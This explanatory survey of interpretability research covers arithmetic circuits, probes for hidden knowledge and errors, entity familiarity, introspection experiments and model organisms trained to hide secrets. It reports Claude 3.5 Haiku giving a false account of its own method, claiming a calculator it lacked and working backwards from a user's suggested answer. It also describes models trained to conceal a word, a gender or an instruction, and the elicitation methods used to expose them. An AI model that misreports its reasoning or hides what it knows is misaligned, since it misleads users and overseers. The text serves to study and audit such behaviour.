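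The circular method also appears in networks that don't read tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers presented as images.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that examine how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using a large dictionary of features, and then traced how the features influenced one another. They also plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which fully describes the feature's behaviour on these problems.

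Researchers found that the model adds 36 + 59 using two main paths that run in parallel. One path estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, with a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

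The feature for "6 and 9" acts like one entry in a memorised addition table. The companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains why a model needs such entries. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total f is above zero. If a and b contribute separately, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, so the model first has to recognise particular pairs.

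The researchers tested the two paths by reversing the activity of selected features. Reversing the feature for the final 6 of "36" disabled the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The last digit looks as if the model had added 9 to 9. But reversing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The interventions are better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how the paths combine.

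### The method the model describes

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer "95" in that same conversation and found the same features as before. Haiku had described a correct way to add, but not the one it had used. According to Anthropic, a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shapes the circuits that do the arithmetic. In Ryle's terms, the model knows how to add, but its knowledge that people carry the one does not describe how it does so. Haiku had to answer in one word before explaining itself, so the result does not rule out that a model uses carrying when it writes out the steps first.

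Written working can also be misleading. In another experiment, Haiku was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. Its features showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the supposed cosine changed to match. Without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one. But when a problem required the square root of 0.64, Haiku did compute the square root of 64, as its written steps implied, and a suggested wrong answer did not change that result. Reading the written steps alone would not have revealed which calculations Haiku had done.

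### Heuristics or trigonometry

Two studies seem to disagree about how open models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the arithmetic, and most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron makes every answer between 150 and 180 more likely. If another does the same for answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and further neurons can raise 158 above the other two.

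Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of heuristic they had defined in advance. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers had expected the model to fail where too few heuristics applied.

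Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that they use the Clock. They found that these models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, a shape they call a generalised helix. Anthropic's example then works out as follows:

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
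|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle alone could give the answer, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would turn one into the other. On the circle of 10, they are 36° apart.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only the fitted helix for the first number into a run on a different sum. This restored 86% as much support for the original answer as patching in the whole activation. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions restored 73%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

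The two accounts are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle of 2, and one that favours a range of answers could be reading the line or the circle of 100. Anthropic's researchers describe their two paths as essentially a high-precision and a low-precision version of the trigonometric method. But they also found features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which do not fit a description in terms of circles, so the trigonometric account probably leaves something out. The most important step is also unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed which MLP layers turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, but not how, so the evidence cannot distinguish the Clock from something like the Pizza.

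Each study reports how much it explains, but the figures measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues found that a subset of attention heads and MLP layers preserved 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance on problems it gets right. This shows that the subset is nearly sufficient, but it does not test their description of what the neurons do. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from their formula and kept about 75% of those neurons' performance. This figure is lower, but it comes from a more demanding test because the formula had to supply the neurons' inputs.

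According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), finding a unified account of arithmetic in language models is still an open problem. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) analyses ten components of Llama 3 8B that seem relevant when it adds three numbers, and treats four of them as causally redundant. Two of those four are attention heads with a strong signal in the logit lens, so a researcher relying on the lens alone would have included them in the explanation.

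### What a circuit can show that a test score cannot

Studying a circuit can reveal a skill before test scores do. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon solved all the training problems but failed the new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly generalised, a phenomenon called grokking. Between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, its loss (the error measure that training minimises) barely changed on either set of problems, but removing the five circles harmed its answers to the training problems more and more. The network was replacing memorised sums with a general method before it could solve new problems. Nanda and colleagues could see this only because they had already identified the circles in the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

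A circuit can also show that a model uses one skill in many places. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. The model correctly predicted that the volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. Correct answers alone would not have shown that the model used the same skill for sums and citations, because a model with two separate skills could also give them.

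The evidence covers only a narrow range of arithmetic. The studies of open models used numbers that fit in one token, whereas Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately and so must need further steps to combine them. Even in GPT-J, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations. Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku failed to reproduce about a fifth of the MLP layers' output, and the traces do not show why attention heads attend where they do.

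For less exact skills, researchers cannot plot a feature's response to every possible problem. In a medical example from the first of Anthropic's two papers, Haiku has to suggest one further question about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it, and they led to a question about disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead asked about a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disease. This is good evidence that the suspected diagnosis influenced the question. But the researchers chose a textbook case, and they warn against trusting a model's medical answers on this basis. Tracing one case also does not show what procedure the model would follow with other patients.

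## Answers a model has but does not give, and whether it knows what it knows

A model can misdescribe its own workings, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it gave a false account of how it adds. Its answers can also understate what it has learned about the world. For example, a model may name the wrong maker of a bus although its activations favour the right one, and a researcher who reads only its answers would conclude that it doesn't know. Nobody trained the models discussed here to keep secrets, so if one has an answer and fails to give it, the error arises in turning its activations into words.

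### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Asking one question and marking one answer is a weak test of knowledge. The answer can change with the wording, or with the random sampling of words, and a model that says "NYC" might not accept "New York City". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore score many candidate answers to the same question. They pair every right answer a with every plausible wrong answer b, and define the model's knowledge of the question q as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

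K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

S is any method that uses the model to rate an answer, so K depends on the method chosen. The full definition also averages K over all phrasings of the question. An external method uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal one can also use the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

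One of their example questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The table shows how three methods scored six candidate answers in Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
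| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If the score is the probability of generating each answer, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. If the model instead judges whether each proposed answer is true, K rises to 5/8 (the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count). A linear probe on the activations ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it scores "Volvo" only just above "BMW Group" and gives even the best answer less than 0.5. K ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a perfect K does not mean that the probe found a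 strong signal.

K resembles the AUROC used for truth probes, but is calculated over the answers to a single question. Gekhman and colleagues argue that this makes K better evidence of knowledge. A probe that sorts unrelated statements into true and false may only be detecting the model's uncertainty, and a model can register that an answer is wrong without having the right one.

They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions, such as who wrote a book or who someone married. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the right answer if it had not come up. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, using its correct answer and a wrong one it had produced. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher average K than any external method.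 The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Of the external methods, asking the model whether an answer was true always worked best. In Llama, K measured this way was much closer to the probe's value than K measured by the probability of generating the answer. Some of the knowledge that looks hidden is therefore available to anyone who can see the output probabilities and asks the model whether an answer is true.

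For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01. The probe is unlikely to have learned to spot answers that the researchers had inserted, because its positive training examples were answers the models had given themselves.

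Averaged over the three models, taking the most likely token at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the candidates when it was missing raised it to 32.0%. Nobody could use the last method in practice, since it requires already knowing the answer, but it indicates that the models could often recognise an answer they could not produce. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

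They used only one phrasing of each question and acknowledge that they did not check whether the models knew related facts. A model that ranks the right author first may still be unable to do anything else with that fact.

### Probes for a model's own mistakes

Most of the truth probes described earlier classified statements researchers had written. A correctness probe instead predicts whether an answer the model has given, or is about to give, is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that such probes work much better at some tokens than at others. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", changing "Hartford" would change whether the answer is correct, so they read the activation there instead of at the end of the text. On trivia questions, this raised the AUROC for a version of Mistral 7B from 0.71 to 0.85. The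 best method that used only output probabilities reached 0.75.

They then let the probe choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose most on questions where the model had shown no preference for the right answer, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question. As in the later work on hidden knowledge, the activations helped pick out a right answer that the model usually would not have given.

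When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of their ten datasets, it often did better than chance on another but rarely better than output probabilities alone, so the probes were not general error detectors. They transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two that both require recalling facts. The researchers conclude that models represent several kinds of truthfulness, which agrees with the later finding that truth directions are partly specific to a dataset.

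Another of their results pointed to a more serious problem, which is that consistent mistakes seem to be much harder to detect than answers that vary. They grouped trivia questions by how the model's answers varied over 30 attempts, and trained probes to tell the groups apart. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. For questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

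### Thresholds, associations and difficult questions

A model that answers "yes" to every question may still contain information about which answers are correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, logical premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model said yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

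Most of that information had reached the output. The model answers yes whenever the margin, its score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", is above zero. If two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.2 and two invalid ones have 2.7 and 2.1, the model says yes to all four, even though it ranks the valid ones higher. Raising the threshold to 2.93, the value Villuri and colleagues fitted, separates the valid from the invalid. In the real data, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-weight version, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008.

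Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. This is well supported for their logic task, but a bad threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when the same number is added to all of them. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared their probe with the model's own probability of calling an answer true. Larger models therefore seem to have very little hidden knowledge about whether a conclusion follows, but may have more about obscure facts.

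The logic experiment also shows how a probe can succeed without detecting the model's judgement of whether a conclusion follows from the premises. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still identify the valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the invalid ones were implausible on their own. When the invalid conclusion was a grammatical sentence made by swapping the roles of things in the valid one, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Those cases are much better evidence that the model had worked out whether the conclusion followed.

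In a separate test, models had to write the conclusions themselves. Ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better. The models often failed by writing fragments, which were obviously wrong. Short factual answers contain fewer such clues, so this objection probably applies less to the trivia experiments.

Another objection is that correctness probes detect whether the model is recalling something. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of factual error. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may say she was born in Portland because that is a likely city. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is probably relying on a real association between him and the city, which would also help it say where he taught law.

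To sort errors into these kinds, they stopped attention from carrying information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others.

| Method, Llama 3 8B | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, other errors |
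|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row uses no information from inside the model, but for errors without an association it comes within 0.06 of the best probe. Neither popularity nor the answer's probability helps with associated errors. The probes do better than chance on these, so the activations contain some information about correctness, but too little to rely on. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to decline questions on which it made errors. After training, it declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind, but only 33% of the associated kind.

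Their sorting method partly guarantees that associated errors will resemble correct answers, since both have to depend strongly on the subject. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but point out that interventions on the subject's representation and on the last token show the same resemblance. The practical problem remains either way, because associated errors mostly concern popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about.

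A probe might also do well by detecting that a question is hard. Orgad and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written any answer. A different model reading the same question might detect its difficulty just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the question. Over all questions, probes on the other model's activations often predicted this as well as probes on the model's own.

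This comparison is flawed because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on Llama could predict Gemma's success by predicting Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. A model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but none on mathematics. A likely reason is that each model has memorised somewhat different facts, which an outside observer can't see, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem is visible in the problem. A model's activations seem to carry some private information about what it can recall, but most of a correctness probe's success does not depend on that information.

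### Familiar names and the decision to answer

A model that can't answer should say so, which requires it to register the gap before it makes something up. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, using sparse autoencoders. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if it got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they scored every feature at the last token of the name:

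score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

A feature active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They scored each feature on four kinds of entity and chose the one whose lowest score was highest, so it had to work for all four. They found an "unknown" feature the same way, but with the subtraction reversed. In the 2-billion-weight model, the "known" feature responds to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" feature responds to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

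These features affect whether the model answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions, and even one about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

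The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. The later attention heads that fetch facts from the end of a name attend less to that position when the name is unfamiliar. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot. They suggest that the later training taught the model to decline based on a signal it already had.

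Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline questions by default. The 2025 Anthropic study that traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 also found that features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for familiar people and things suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku did not recognise the name and declined to answer. When they activated the features for a known answer, it said that he plays chess.

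The same mechanism could explain some ordinary false answers. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. They suggest that Haiku recognised the name, which switched off its default refusal, but could not recall a suitable title. A mechanism that responds to the name does not distinguish knowing who somebody is from knowing the particular fact in question. This fits the finding that errors about familiar subjects are the hardest to detect.

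More recent work finds that a model can have a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still not use it to abstain. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In every model family, probes that read the end of the question, before any answer, could distinguish real from invented names. Yet only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer without special prompting. Qwen3-14B had the signal but kept making up answers, and even for the most popular tenth of the real names, only 16% of its answers were correct.

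In Gemma-4-12B, adding or subtracting a single familiarity direction raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered it for unknown names from 73% to zero. The intervention worked well both ways, whereas the "known" feature in Gemma 2 had a weak effect.

Brzezinka provides some evidence that familiarity depends on what the model has learned, and not just on facts about the world such as how famous a person is. Among real names, the probe's score correlated much more strongly with Wikipedia page views in models with extra training on Polish text. The correlation was 0.102 for one base model with 12 billion weights and 0.277 for the version trained further on Polish. The people were equally famous in both cases, so the change must have come from the model. For two models tested, familiarity also helped predict errors after controlling for page views.

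This is a modest kind of self-knowledge. The signal depends on what the model has stored and can control whether the model answers, but it has less influence on what the model reports about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards yes even for unknown ones, and strengthening the "known" feature made it only slightly more likely to say yes.

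### Noticing a planted thought

Reports about internal states are hard to check, because researchers rarely know what state the model is in. They can solve this by creating the state themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2025, and describes them in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). To plant the concept of bread, researchers record the model's activations on a prompt about bread, subtract those on neutral prompts, and add the difference v to the residual stream h:

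h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. They tell the model that they inject a "thought" in half the trials, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. The swap from "elephant" to "lightning" described earlier was a variant of this test.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In another experiment, he made a model's reply begin with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the word's concept into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intentional.

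In the main result, naming the injected concept is less impressive than noticing the injection, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to talk about bread whatever the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* treats the noticing as the part that needs explaining, since a push towards bread should not make a model say that someone has tampered with its activations. One proposed mechanism is a set of neurons that respond when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. Such neurons would detect an anomaly without representing what it was.

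Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that this is roughly what happens. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, which had none. With injections, the results depended heavily on the layer:

| Model | Reports an injection, range across layers | Also names the right concept |
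|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant and concrete words, whatever concept the researchers had planted. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect near misses, such as "butter" for "bread".

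In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald put the planted word into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, so that it seemed to have said "Bread." for no reason. Without an injection, the models never claimed to detect one. With an injection, the visible word helped them name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. When the researchers stopped steering before the model began its reply, correct naming fell sharply. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, perhaps because continued steering takes time to produce the right word. These results suggest that the models first detect a disturbance and then identify its content by other means.

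Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential theory of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. On their reading, people can tell that something unusual has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was.

The evidence for detection is also weaker than the clean control trials suggest. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection when asked about *another* model as when asked about themselves, which indicates a bias towards answering yes to such questions. At one of the better layers, under strong steering, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a planted thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so it probably does detect some injections.

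The models may also detect more injections than they report. When a model denied noticing anything, the logit lens often showed that the injection had made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers than in trials without an injection. Late layers then reversed this. On ordinary questions whose answer was no, injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no".

Researchers still disagree about whether models have any access to the content. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used steering to plant a concept during the first turn of a conversation, removed it before the second, and asked the model to choose the concept from a list of nine. The text of the conversation gave no clue. Random guesses would carry 0 bits of information about the right choice, and perfect identification would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The model's choices carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits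 across all 24 conditions, so information about the content must have survived. But steering leaves traces in the activations for the first turn, which attention can still read during the second, and these may simply make the model more likely to choose the planted word. *Latent Introspection* acknowledges that such traces, together with a general signal that something is unusual, could explain both how the model detects that a concept was planted and how it chooses the right one.

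Models can learn to detect and name injected concepts much better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa, who gave models a small amount of extra training on detecting injections. The best results were 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms. The failure to name concepts is therefore not a fixed limit of these networks. However, the extra training changes the weights, so it may have created an ability that the original model lacked. A model trained to report vectors that researchers planted may also still be unable to tell whether it recalled or guessed an answer.

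## Secrets planted in a model by its trainers

Researchers can train lasting knowledge into a model's weights, just as they can plant a thought in its activations, and in both cases they know what a correct report would be. A model deliberately trained to have a known property is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies that biologists breed to have a known mutation. If the property is a secret, researchers can score any method of finding it against the right answer, which nobody would know for a secret the model picked up by accident. They can also run the method on the original model to see whether it "finds" the secret there too.

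### Right answers for Alice, wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob. One set of questions was about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. The mistaken rule was to say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich:

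| City | Right answer | Model's answer with "Alice" | Model's answer with "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | yes | yes |
| New York | yes | yes | no |
| Sydney | no | no | yes |
| Rio de Janeiro | no | no | no |

They made 96 of these models from eight open models and twelve sets of questions. They then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. With Bob, the two answers differ, as with New York and Sydney, so the test shows which one the probe predicts. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the right answer. Probes on later layers sometimes gave the answer the model was about to give instead.

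Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the difference between truthful and untruthful answers a probe could make up:

share recovered = (A − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

Here A is the probe's AUROC for the right answers on Bob's prompts, A₁ is the AUROC of a probe trained on right answers and tested on Alice's prompts, and A₀ is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between A₀ and A₁. In a harder test, probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, because in practice people can label only questions they can answer. The best probe then recovered about 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against an A₀ of 0.53 and an A₁ of 0.87. CCS recovered 54%. It recovered only 15% when trained on all the questions, although its supposed advantage is that it can learn from unlabelled ones.

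They also looked for a warning sign that needs no examples of wrong answers. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's scores departed from that pattern. This measure separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It worked less well on three datasets where the model answered Alice and Bob similarly, so it was not just detecting the name.

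Keeping track of the right answers was useful for these models because they had to give them to Alice. A model that always answered wrongly might not keep track of them. It is also unclear whether the models were concealing anything, since some prompts asked whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the northern hemisphere, and "no" could be an honest answer even if the city is there. The probes could still recover the right answers when Bob was in the prompt, whereas probes that Lampinen and colleagues later tested in long conversations gave results that changed with the character the model was playing.

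### A word, an instruction and the user's gender

Later model organisms were trained to deny what they knew. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which it hints at a secret word without saying it. The word was not in the prompt or the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was trained on. Both white-box and black-box methods recovered the word.

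The same team's *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used a harder set of tests. One version of Gemma 2 9B hid a word, such as "gold". Another gave advice suited to one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, without revealing the instruction. The models had clearly learned to use their secrets. When asked to give hints about a word of its choice, the model with the hidden word scored about as well as an ordinary model that had the word in its prompt.

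A smaller model then acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from one exchange and the output of one detection method. In ordinary conversations, words from the logit lens or features from a sparse autoencoder usually helped the auditor. The same readings from the original models didn't help, except slightly with the Base64 instruction, which the original Llama could already partly decode. So the white-box methods were detecting something that the secret training had added.

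When the exchange was a direct request for the secret, black-box methods did best instead. The most effective ones got the model to continue a text in which the secret would naturally come next, either in its own voice or in the user's. They uncovered the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. White-box methods also improved on reading the refusal alone, but by less. Almost no method uncovered the hidden word.

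Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a request without using its secret. The activations during a refusal may then contain no trace of the secret. A white-box search therefore has to include prompts on which the model uses the secret, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret may not know which prompts those are.

White-box methods had looked much better on the hidden word in a draft of the same paper. That draft's training data contained no unrelated conversations, and the model's activations were always biased towards the secret. For the final version, Cywiński and colleagues added at least ten times as many unrelated examples as ones about the secret.

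### Asking a second model about the activations

Instead of giving an auditor a list of words or features, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations in plain language. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with extra training. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own residual stream h at a placeholder:

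h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added vector always has the same length as h. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5, so the formula rescales v = (0, 20) to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result. Because the original length of v has no effect, the oracle can accept activations from different layers without further adjustment.

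Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activation. All the training activations came from the original models, but the oracles could also read secrets that researchers had trained into copies of those models. On the models Cywiński and colleagues built, an oracle named the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method scored 52%, but the best black-box methods scored far higher than both.

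In another test, the researchers trained models on biographies of invented people, such as Maria Silva, whose favourite food is pizza. They gave the oracles activations from a prompt containing only the person's name and asked about the food. The oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly. The oracles may not account for all of this gap, since a model that has just read someone's name does not necessarily have their favourite food in its activations.

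Oracles also make things up. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and false ones when asked for details. Many of their apparent successes came from text inversion, the failure Barez and colleagues warn about, in which the oracle reconstructs the prompt. Text inversion can't explain how an oracle finds a word that never appears in the text, but it is a serious problem in ordinary use, where someone could just read the text.

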